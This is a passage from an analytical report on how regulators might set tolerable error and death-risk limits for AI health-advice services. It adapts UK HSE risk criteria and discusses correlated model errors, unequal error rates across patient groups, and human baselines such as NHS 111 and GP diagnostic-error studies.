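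The allowable error rate also depends on whose risk the regulator calculates. HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives next to the plant, rather than to the average citizen. The equivalent for an advice service might be someone with a serious long-term illness who asks 60 questions a year, 1 in 10 of them urgent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the public limit then allows an error rate of 0.33%, about a fifteenth of the figure for the average user.

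### Using up the whole limit on one hazard

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers often misapply HSE's limits. The four consultants, who advise chemical plants and similar sites, often see engineers compare the risk from a single accident scenario with a limit meant to cover every hazard a person faces. This happens especially when engineers decide how reliable a plant's automatic safety systems have to be. If the target is too lenient, the process is not adequately protected, and if it is too strict, the company spends a great deal on equipment it doesn't need.

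Another mistake is to tighten the individual limit when more people are exposed, on the reasoning that a limit of 1 in 100,000 for one person should become 1 in a million for each of ten people. Individual risk does not depend on how many others share it. The risk to a group also matters, but it needs its own limits.

Stanley and colleagues accept HSE's numbers and object only to how companies use them. AI operators could easily repeat this misuse. Suppose that a tenth of urgent questions concern chest pain, and that an operator tests the service on chest pain alone against the full limit of 1 in 10,000. The formula then allows an error rate of 50% on chest pain. If the operator tests nine other kinds of emergency in the same way, the service can pass all ten tests while exposing each user to a total risk of 1 in 1,000.

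Stanley and colleagues define individual risk as the sum of all the hazards a person meets at work and at home, and a single site could never be assessed against a limit on that total. But HSE's own documents set the public limit for the risk from "any single large scale hazardous plant", which answers part of the critique. One plant may therefore use the whole allowance, though a single scenario within it may not. For AI advice, the natural counterpart of the plant is the whole service, so the operator should add up the risks from every kind of error and compare the total with the limit.

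A person who uses a chatbot at home, an AI triage line at the surgery and an app from the pharmacy would still be exposed to three full allowances. To prevent this, the railway criteria divide the total in advance by 20, and the aviation criteria divide it by 100. A regulator who expects people to consult several AI services could do the same, but would have to admit, as the aviation regulators did, that the divisor is a guess.

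*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds to the confusion by carelessly describing the British nuclear limits as risks of death "per plant-year". A reader could take this to mean the chance that a plant kills anyone at all in a year, which would be a far stricter limit than HSE's.

### How well the limits suit advice

HSE's three limits cover only death, whereas much of the harm from bad advice is disability, pain or a late diagnosis. The railway standard extends its limit to injuries, allowing ten times the rate of deaths for serious injuries and a hundred times for light ones. HSE can seldom say how likely a given exposure to a hazardous substance is to cause a given disease, so for substances that have serious effects and no known safe level, it limits the exposure itself. It sets the maximum at what is reasonably practicable in the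 work where exposure is hardest to control, and employers must reduce exposure as far below that as they reasonably can.

A regulator could treat severe errors in the same way, by setting a maximum rate that a well-run service can achieve even on difficult cases. This would avoid the long chain of assumptions needed to link an error to a death. But the limit would then reflect what developers can currently do, and the remaining harm might not be tolerable. It seems safer to set both kinds of limit and apply whichever is stricter.

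The public limit is also meant for imposed risks, and some people choose far higher ones. HSE estimates that someone who goes solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a year. That might seem to justify a higher limit for a chatbot that people choose to use than for a system installed by their doctor's surgery.

At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 and 20 questions a year, each question carries a risk of 1 in 200,000. HSE gives the same figure for a scuba dive and a similar one, 1 in 185,000 (from 1987), for an anaesthetic. Divers know that diving is dangerous, and surgical patients have an anaesthetist watching over them, but someone who asks about a headache probably doesn't think they are taking a risk. Consent to a risk counts for little when people are unaware of it, so there is a good case for applying the public limit to both kinds of service unless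 the operator tells users, in terms they can understand, how often the advice is wrong.

Another difference is that people who live near a chemical works are mostly healthy, while people who ask for medical advice may already be ill. An annual limit spreads the risk over a year in which most questions are harmless. In an emergency, on the same assumptions as before, a service with a 5% error rate gives a person a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying because of its advice. The annual figure is the right one for comparing AI with other hazards, but a patient with crushing chest pain would reasonably care more about the risk in an emergency.

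The hardest problem is that withholding advice can also kill people. HSE's framework leaves some room for this. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support, and that anyone who avoids one risk is usually choosing another. But the upper limit applies to the harm an activity does, without subtracting the deaths it prevents.

Enforcing the upper limit could mean banning a service that saves lives. Suppose that, without any advice, people wrongly stay at home in 20% of emergencies. With the same assumptions about the number of emergencies and what follows, their annual risk of death from this is 8 in 10,000. Now they get an AI service that is wrong in 10% of emergencies. Half of them act on its mistakes, and everyone follows its correct advice, so they wrongly stay at home in only 5% of emergencies and the risk falls to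 2 in 10,000. The service has prevented three quarters of the deaths, but the remaining risk is still over the limit, so a regulator who enforced the limit would ban the service.

HSE allows an activity above the limit to continue for exceptional reasons, and a lack of any other source of advice could be one. Near chemical plants, HSE advises against most new housing where the risk of death is above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the risk it tolerates from an existing plant. Its reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, while making existing sites safer can cost a lot. By the same logic, the limit for AI advice should be strict where patients can easily reach a nurse instead, because they lose little if the regulator refuses to allow it. Where they would otherwise get no help, the comparison with existing services should carry more weight than the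 absolute limit.

HSE also applies somewhat different planning criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes, whose occupants are more vulnerable. For the same reason, a service for parents of newborn babies could have a stricter limit than one for healthy adults.

### Who should fix the limits

HSE holds that a society can decide how much risk to impose on people only through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. Campos and colleagues apply the same principle to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They define risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI, preferably stated as the probability and severity of harm over a period of time. They argue that regulators should, in principle, set it through a democratically legitimate process, as in aviation. Until regulators do, developers should state their own tolerance publicly, after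 consulting the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

Campos and colleagues think AI developers currently decide how much risk other people will bear without saying so. A company in effect makes this decision whenever it chooses which safeguards to add and which to leave out, and outsiders mostly can't tell what it decided. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had set an explicit risk tolerance of the kind they describe.

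Their scheme also connects the tolerance to things a company can measure. A risk indicator tracks how dangerous the system is, and a control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. Once the tolerance is fixed, the value of the risk indicator determines the minimum value of the control indicator. In the formula for advice, the error rate can serve as the risk indicator and the share of errors that someone corrects in time as the control indicator. At the public limit, half of the errors people act on must be corrected in time if the error rate is 5%, and three quarters if it is 10%. An operator with a weaker model could therefore comply by paying for more human checking.

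Raman and colleagues want many parties to set thresholds through deliberation, and would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds soon than wait for better data. Their report followed the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to define the level at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. It is a guide to setting limits, mostly for severe and large-scale harms. It contains no red lines of its own, so a health regulator would have to supply the numbers.

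Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to letting developers set any of these limits. They take from Starr the principle that, in a democracy, technical experts measure the risk and others decide whether to accept it, and they argue that AI companies now do both. They say the companies have an interest in rapid adoption and use the supposed arms race with China to excuse weaker limits than those in established industries. The companies' safety frameworks aim to avoid "catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the word. The paper is mainly about military AI, and its claim that companies will race to the bottom is a prediction. But the conflict of interest it describes applies equally to a company that sells health advice, since every emergency referral added for safety makes the product more annoying to use.

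Later evidence supports part of the objection. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model becomes able to do certain things. These thresholds stand in for a limit on harm, but they don't show how many injuries or deaths the company would tolerate. The proposal by Campos and colleagues would partly fix this, because others could compare a published figure with HSE's and criticise it. A developer who announced a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 for health advice would have to explain why patients deserve no more protection than coalface workers did in 1992. The danger is that an interim figure could become the official one.

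Even in the nuclear industry, who should decide what risk is tolerable is again an open question. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review commissioned by the Prime Minister, recommended that the government take responsibility for defining tolerable risk in the sector. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), the government supported all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* explains that the findings of the expert panel on tolerability will inform the principles the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses to judge safety. ONR's *Consultation Document* said the regulator was keen to publish the new principles in 2026 but open to revising them again afterwards.

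That division of labour would suit AI advice too. Ministers, who answer to voters, would set the tolerable risk of death and serious harm. The health regulator would turn it into error rates for particular uses and revise them as evidence on the assumptions came in. Developers would supply the measurements, but could influence what counts as good enough only through public consultation, like everyone else.

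## Limiting errors that repeat across many people or fall on one group

An AI advice service with enough users can cause many deaths even when each user's risk is very low. Suppose ten million people use a service, and its errors give each of them a 1 in a million risk of dying in a year, a level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The expected number of deaths is ten a year. At 1 in 10,000, the most HSE tolerates for the public, it would be 1,000.

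The benefits also grow with the number of users, so a fixed cap on a service's total deaths would mostly penalise services for being popular. Splitting the service into ten smaller ones with the same error rate would satisfy the cap without saving anyone. However, a single fault can reach all the users at once, which does justify a second limit. Such a fault creates societal risk, the chance that many people are harmed, which HSE assesses separately from the risk to any one person.

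### The limit on accidents that kill many people

HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion is meant for major industrial sites, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate. It is based on the case of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

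HSE developed the criterion with frequency-number curves (FN-curves). The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents that kill N or more people are likely. Suppose a plant could have three accidents: a fire that kills 5 people (1 in 1,000 a year), an explosion that kills 60 (1 in 10,000) and a gas release that kills 200 (1 in 20,000). At N = 50, the curve adds the frequencies of the explosion and the gas release, which gives about 1 in 6,700 a year, so the plant meets the criterion. At N = 100, the curve includes only the gas release.

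HSE's criterion is one point on this chart, and analysts can draw a line through it to set limits for other numbers of deaths. If they assume that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare, the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year.

### Treating a faulty update as an accident

The criterion fits an AI service badly. A faulty model update would kill people one at a time, in different towns, and each death could pass for an ordinary death from a heart attack or sepsis, whereas an explosion kills its victims together and soon becomes widely known. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, which are much more like explosions than AI errors are.

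The existing limits could miss errors that cause many deaths. Suppose ten million people each ask 20 questions a year, and 1 in 50 of those questions is urgent. That makes 4 million urgent questions a year. On the assumptions used earlier, 1 in 200 wrong answers to urgent questions leads to a death. If an update makes the model miss one kind of emergency every time, and that kind accounts for 1% of urgent questions, the service will give 40,000 wrong answers a year. That is enough to cause 200 deaths a year, or 50 every three months.

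Averaged over all users, the added risk is only 1 in 50,000 a year, well within the public limit. It would also be hard to detect in mortality statistics, because at the background rate of about 1 in 100 a year, about 25,000 of the ten million users would die in three months anyway.

A regulator could adapt the criterion by treating each fault as one event that lasts from the day it enters the service until someone corrects it. The chance of a fault that kills 50 or more people would then have to be below 1 in 5,000 a year. For an operator who updates the model every month, fewer than one update in 60,000 could introduce such a fault, which no operator could demonstrate from experience. Finding faults quickly is more realistic. If the operator in the example noticed the fault within a week, the expected number of deaths would be about four, which is one reason to monitor a service closely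 after every update.

Public reaction is a poor guide to how strictly to limit these errors. HSE observes that a disaster such as a train crash can make a risk unacceptable to society even though the average risk to each person is low. Fifty deaths at home over three months may provoke no reaction until someone connects them.

### One model and many doctors

Doctors' mistakes are less likely than an AI model's to happen all at once. Suppose 10,000 patients have the same unusual form of an emergency, and a different doctor sees each of them. If each doctor independently has a 5% chance of missing it, they will miss about 500 cases, and almost certainly between 400 and 600. Now suppose all 10,000 patients ask the same model, and there is a 5% chance that it will miss every case and a 95% chance that it will miss none. The expected number of missed cases is still 500, but the actual number will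 be either zero or 10,000.

Both cases are simplified, since doctors share textbooks and guidelines, and a model may answer the same question differently on different days. Once someone finds the fault in a model, the developer can correct it for every user, whereas retraining thousands of doctors takes years.

Asking the model again offers limited protection. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small open model answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models make fewer errors, but getting the same reply twice from any model still tells a patient less than getting the same opinion from two doctors.

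### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models would help more if they failed on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions and the other from 71 models on 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

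A test of newer models found the same pattern. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) put 100 questions to five models in English and Turkish. The models were right 97.7% of the time. On each of the five questions that produced two or more errors, every model that erred chose the same wrong option.

Tempting wrong options may explain some of these shared errors, but models also fail together when they write their own answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as Chen's statistical model predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. If the 5.2% figure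 is right, no system that chooses among these models' answers could be correct on more than 94.8% of the problems.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The formula is

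effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the models together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

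People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than AI models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A doctor may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, all now old, on 2,133 written cases. When a model's list omitted the right diagnosis, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time.

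That benefit is easy to lose. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. They want each hospital to measure how often its clinicians and its model are wrong on the same cases. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), but both are wrong in 1.5%, so the model catches fewer of the clinicians' errors than its accuracy suggests.

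Most of these studies used exam questions or puzzles, and none measured deaths or real emergencies. They still give a regulator good reason not to count a second model as an independent safeguard until someone has measured how much the two models' errors overlap. They also support applying a societal limit to everything that runs on the same underlying model, whichever company sells it. HSE's criterion similarly treats a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods as a single activity.

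### How an average hides a group

A shared fault can also affect mainly one group of patients. Suppose a service recognises 95% of emergencies overall, but only 77% in a group that makes up 10% of patients, perhaps people who describe their symptoms in a second language. It must recognise 97% of emergencies among the other patients, because 0.1 × 77% + 0.9 × 97% = 95%. The table shows the results for 1,000 emergencies. Its annual risks assume the same chain from error to death as before.

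| | Emergencies | Missed | Sensitivity | Annual risk of death per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 23 | 77% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 27 | 97% | about 1 in 17,000 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

The average risk just meets the public limit, but people in the group face more than four times that limit. An update could also make the group worse off without changing the average. If it raised everyone else's sensitivity to 99% and lowered the group's to 59%, overall sensitivity would still be 95%.

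HSE avoids this problem by assessing the risk to a separate hypothetical person for each exposed population. For radiation from a nuclear site, one might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, and another might be someone who eats a lot of the local food most likely to be contaminated. Inspectors who follow the HSE guidance *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* consider the hypothetical people at greatest risk, and may give extra weight to the number of children and elderly people nearby.

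### Evidence of unequal error rates

Recent evidence on whether errors in AI health advice fall more on some groups is mixed, and much of it is too imprecise to settle the question. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, sex and other details. ChatGPT Health understated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them. In one version of a diabetic emergency, the service understated the urgency in four of eight answers for Black patients and one of eight for white patients, which is worrying but could easily be chance.

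*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reported no significant racial differences for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate for Hispanic men than for white men with one prompting method (odds ratio 0.91), and Gemini 2.5 Flash was less accurate for Asian men than for Black men with another (0.87). The researchers made 108 such comparisons for text-only models, and chance alone would make about five look significant at the usual 5% level.

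Models' recommendations can also differ between groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

AI advice may be less accurate in some languages than in others, but such a gap is not inevitable. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues found that accuracy on professionally translated exam questions was within 0.6 percentage points in Turkish and English. However, a frightened patient with limited English writes differently from an exam question. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that developers' data often include too few older adults, that evaluations rarely cover dialects or limited English, and that disadvantages can compound in someone who has several.

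### A limit for every group or for the average

A limit on the average error rate can save more people in total than a limit for each group. Suppose a regulator has to choose between the service in the table, which misses 50 of 1,000 emergencies, and another that recognises 93% of emergencies in every group and so misses 70. A limit on the average favours the first service, but a requirement of at least 90% sensitivity for every group rules it out. The second service misses 20 more emergencies overall, but it misses 7 in the disadvantaged group instead of 23.

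HSE's framework supports setting a limit on each group's error rate, because its own upper limits are equity-based and so apply to each person. Once every group is within the limit, the average error rate is a reasonable guide to further improvements. A limit for each group is also better than requiring equal error rates across groups, because a developer could meet that requirement by making the service worse for the majority.

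The main practical objection is that small groups cannot be tested precisely. A test on 1,000 emergencies would include only about 10 from a group that makes up 1% of patients. If the service recognises 9 of those 10, its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be anywhere between 60% and 98%. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as old age and limited English, are even smaller. Also, if a regulator tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, a perfectly fair service has a 64% chance of failing at least one test.

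A regulator can measure errors in a small group more precisely by giving it a larger share of the test cases than it has of patients. With 500 emergencies from the group, a measured sensitivity of 95% would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The regulator can also limit the number of tests by naming the groups in advance and choosing those for whom there is a specific reason to expect worse advice.

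Amoei and colleagues propose a rule for their own audit that would also suit checks on groups. If the margin of error includes the limit, the hospital must either judge more cases or restrict the system's use. The rule is demanding because, by their calculation, even a model whose errors really were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000.

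Wang and colleagues apply a similar principle to types of answer rather than groups of patients. They point out that a confidence threshold can be valid on average but badly wrong within a subpopulation, so they set one for each type. Their system declines to answer when a model's repeated answers never converge, with the drawback that it answers fewer questions.

An operator can restrict the system's use without refusing patients help. If it cannot show that the service is safe for babies or for people with limited English, it can send their calls straight to a nurse. This is harder for ethnic groups, because the service may not know a caller's ethnicity and many callers would resent being asked. Where no nurse is available, the regulator has to compare the uncertain service with the help these patients would otherwise get, which requires knowing how often that help is wrong.

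## Measuring how often people and existing services get it wrong

The human baseline is the measured error rate of the people or service, such as doctors, nurses or a telephone advice line, that an AI system would replace, assist or be compared with. A regulator needs this baseline to judge whether the AI would make patients safer, but the result depends heavily on which people or service the regulator chooses as the comparison.

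*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, describes one AI system that recognised 95% of cases, compared with 100% for a radiologist, and another that recognised 92%, compared with 33% for local radiologists. The two systems had almost the same sensitivity, but the first looked mediocre and the second excellent because the radiologists' results differed so much. Only two of the 20 studies compared AI with the standard care patients were getting.

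### Choosing whom to compare AI with

| Comparator | In its favour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average clinician | Close to the care most patients get | The average hides large differences between clinicians |
| Careful, competent clinician | The standard courts use for doctors | Nobody has measured this person's error rate |
| Expert with ample time | The best advice available | Few patients ever get it |
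| Actual service, with its delays | What the AI would really replace | A poor service sets a low standard |
| Web search | An easy alternative for someone at home | Results depend on what people type and how they read the answers |
| No advice | What some people would otherwise have | Almost any service looks good beside it |
| Clinician who uses AI | Increasingly what patients get | Changes with every new tool |

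Differences between clinicians can be very large. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) studied 253 clinicians, mostly nurses, who called back patients who had rung NHS 111. Some patients went into hospital within a day of a clinician rating them as non-urgent. After allowing for patients' ages and symptoms, the odds of this were 16 times as high for clinicians near one end of the range as for those near the other. An AI system could match the average clinician and still be much worse than the more careful nurses.

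The competent clinician is a legal standard, which *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes as what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information and resources available at the time. A court applies this standard to one case, so it doesn't need an error rate. A regulator could apply it to each severe error an AI makes in testing, and treat errors that no competent clinician would make as a reason to refuse approval. An expert with ample time is more useful for determining the right answer than for setting the error rate an AI must stay within.

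Delays matter because people who give up waiting get no advice. Callers abandoned nearly 3.7 million calls to NHS 111 in 2022, about 18% of the total (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026, *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call prior to triage*). Suppose that the line gives the right advice to 90% of callers with an emergency who get through, and that emergencies are equally common among callers who hang up. Then only 74% of all callers with an emergency get the right advice from the line. An AI service that answered at once and recognised 85% of emergencies would do worse than the line does for callers who get through, but better than it does for all callers. The advantage would be smaller in practice, since some people who hang up go to hospital anyway.

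Pilbery and colleagues also provide some evidence on what happens when people don't get advice. In Bradford, 5.8% of adults who hung up before getting through went to an emergency department within 72 hours with a problem that needed one, compared with 18% of those who got through. The first group also arrived later, after a median of 10 hours instead of 8. But they may have been less ill to begin with, and the researchers could not tell whether they had used the NHS 111 website instead. The figures don't show how many people came to harm.

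The fairest comparison is with whatever the AI's users would otherwise have had. For a surgery that wants to put AI on its telephone line, that means the existing line, including its delays. For a chatbot open to everyone, it means a mixture of GPs, web searches and no advice at all. In the King's College London poll, only a quarter of people who had used chatbots for health gave long NHS waits as a main reason, so it would be wrong to assume that all users would otherwise have had no advice. This approach would let an AI perform worse where the existing service is worse, which is one reason to keep an absolute upper limit on errors as well.

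### What the studies counted as an error

The most useful British figure comes from *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021), which found errors in 4.3% of about 2,000 face-to-face consultations with adults at 21 general practices in north-west England in 2013 and 2014. An error was a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the evidence available at the time. Two GPs separately read each patient's notes, from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after it. They then discussed every case in which either had found an error and agreed whether to count it.

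The same records support several other rates.

| What counts | Consultations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one GP found an error, working alone | 207 of 2,064 | 10.0% |
| Both GPs found an error, working alone | 35 of 2,064 | 1.7% |
| Both agreed after discussion that an error was at least possible | 89 of 2,057 | 4.3% |
| The same 89, out of consultations with a new diagnosis to make | 89 of 1,199 | 7.4% |
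| Both agreed after discussion that an error was likely or certain | 32 of 2,057 | 1.6% |
| Agreed errors that caused moderate or severe harm | 33 of 2,057 | 1.6% |

A developer who wanted a lenient baseline could accurately quote 10% from the study, and an opponent of AI could accurately quote 1.6%. The two GPs agreed well on which consultations were free of error, but when one found an error, the other had independently found one only 17% of the time.

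Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues cite an American estimate that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about 5% of adults each year. The researchers who produced it combined a study of unusual return visits to primary care with two studies of missed cancers, and used the same definition of an error. An annual rate per person isn't directly comparable with a rate per consultation, even when the percentages are similar. Someone who saw a GP four times a year, with an independent 4.3% chance of an error each time, would have a 16% chance of at least one error in the year.

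Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, used a third denominator, people who had a dangerous disease. They combined error rates from earlier studies with national figures on vascular disease, infections and cancer. Doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% of all patients died or became permanently disabled after such an error. The error rate was 1.5% for heart attacks, 17.5% for strokes and 62.1% for spinal abscesses, which are rare and easily mistaken for ordinary back pain. A single baseline for "emergencies" would therefore depend mostly on which emergencies it included.

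These rates are the closest equivalent to a limit on missed emergencies per 100 emergencies. They count missed diagnoses but not false alarms. Most of the rates for vascular disease and infections come from hospitals, where staff have scanners and blood tests that a telephone nurse lacks. The danger looks tiny when measured per visit, because most patients have nothing dangerous. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the chance of serious harm from a diagnostic error at less than 0.1% per visit.

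Some widely quoted figures rest on weaker evidence. *Framing diagnostic error* gives an estimate that 5.7% of visits to American emergency departments involve a diagnostic error. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the report that produced this estimate extrapolated from four small studies, none of them American.

### How accurate NHS 111 is

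A triage line decides how urgently someone needs care, and can do that well without knowing the diagnosis. Studies of NHS 111 therefore compare its advice with what later happened to the caller. At NHS 111, a call handler with no clinical training first asks the caller a set of questions from a computer. About half of calls then go to a clinician, who rates the urgency again.

Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 calls that went through both stages in 2019 and 2020. The table shows how the ratings compared with patients' hospital use in the next 24 hours.

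| | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted to hospital whom they had rated as needing care within six hours | 94% | 82% |
| Patients rated as needing care within two hours who went to an emergency department | 21% | 46% |

The handlers missed fewer serious cases because they rated far more people as urgent. A fair comparison with an AI system therefore needs both the share of serious cases missed and the share of people rated urgent, measured on the same group of people.

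The clinicians missed 19% of the patients admitted to hospital, but these misses made up only 1.5% of all calls. The 19% may overstate their mistakes, since 63% of these patients went home within a day and a few had come in for planned treatment.

*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) used a much more serious outcome, which was dying or needing organ support within 30 days. It followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire in the first wave of the pandemic. NHS 111 had sent an ambulance or arranged urgent assessment for 74% of those who died or needed organ support. Of the callers advised to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, 1.3% died or needed organ support. But only 56% of the bad outcomes happened in the first week. Some callers were probably only mildly ill when they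 rang, and no adviser could have recognised an emergency that had not yet begun. The share of people with bad outcomes who were given bad advice must therefore be lower than the 26% who did not get an urgent response.

### How a baseline can mislead

People who review medical records usually know the outcome, and a vague symptom looks more like a warning once the reviewer knows that the patient had cancer. This hindsight can make doctors look worse than they were. Missing notes can make doctors look better or worse, because they may hide mistakes or good reasons. Researchers can instead have a computer search the records for signs of trouble, such as an abnormal result that nobody followed up. This is more consistent, but as *A taxonomy of early diagnosis research to guide study design and funding prioritisation* notes, someone has to know in advance which signs to look for.

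Testing doctors on written cases or images, without the patient, has a different problem, which is that it may overstate how often they get it wrong in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies and found that doctors working without AI detected 73% of fractures. Yet the paper also cites missed or delayed diagnoses in only 1.9% to 7.6% of cases when doctors use ordinary X-rays. The denominators may differ, but a doctor who can press on a wrist and order another scan should do better than one who sees only a picture. Many of the test sets also had as many broken bones as intact ones, which is unrealistic.

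Written cases can also make AI look better than it is. The writer of a case knows the diagnosis and chooses which facts to include, whereas a real caller may forget to mention the one that matters. Researchers can address this by using trained callers who pose as patients, as Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) did in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres*. The same callers could ring a nurse and an AI service with the same story, and both the nurse and the AI would have to ask the right questions.

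Studies of real services tend to miss what happens to people who were sent home. Sexton and colleagues counted only hospital visits, so if a nurse told someone to wait and the person died at home, the call would look like a success. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues needed nine months of later records, so they probably missed some patients who died soon after an error. Newman-Toker and colleagues left out deaths from heart attacks, strokes and infections that happened outside hospital. All three studies may therefore undercount the worst human errors. Comparing their results with an AI's results on written cases is unfair to the AI, because every written case has a right answer and the test catches every emergency the AI misses.

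Comparing an AI's single answer with a doctor's whole consultation can distort the result in either direction. In the general practice study, poor follow-up contributed to 48% of the errors, for example when nobody acted on a test result. A chatbot that answers one question has no follow-up to get wrong, so including these errors makes the baseline too lenient. But a GP who is unsure can ask the patient to come back, and may correct the first impression before it does any harm, which can make the baseline too strict. The cleanest comparison is of one decision, such as where a caller should go now, made with the same information.

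### Whether AI faces a double standard

Supporters of AI health advice often complain that critics hold it to a standard they have never applied to the health service. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* traces an early version of this argument to the ethicist Alex John London in 2019. It held that an AI should not have to fully explain its decisions, because doctors often cannot fully explain theirs.

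*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, an online essay, argues that "if potential error disqualifies AI, it should disqualify the existing system too." It points out that nobody warns people away from GPs because GPs misdiagnose some patients, and that delays in getting care also kill people. According to the essay, critics compare AI with an ideal clinician, when many of its users face a long wait or no appointment at all. It argues that these people will ask a chatbot anyway, so improving the answers does more good than warning them off.

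The argument works against anyone who thinks the possibility of error rules AI out. It doesn't show that any particular AI system is good enough, which depends on how its error rate compares with that of people and existing services. The essay puts diagnostic error in primary care at 10% to 15%, two to three times the rate Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues found. It later gives the same range for healthcare in general, which may explain the discrepancy. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* cites a figure of up to 15% for family medicine, internal medicine and emergency departments together. If an AI were wrong in 8% of cases, it would seem to be wrong less often than a GP by the essay's figure, but about twice as often by the measured one.

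The usual reply is that clinicians differ from AI in ways an error rate doesn't measure. They have a duty of care, can examine the patient, and can lose their licence. Some people who make this reply still accept part of the complaint. Rattan (2025) writes as an adviser to Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against legal claims. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, he calls human fallibility an existing weakness in clinical safety and expects that clinicians may become the weak link as AI improves. For now he thinks they remain essential, because AI cannot fully understand a patient's values and circumstances or take over obtaining consent.

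Of these differences, physical examination, which neither AI nor a nurse on the telephone can do, has the clearest effect on error rates. But a baseline from real consultations already includes the benefit of examination, so a regulator who set a stricter limit for AI because it can't examine patients would be counting that benefit twice.

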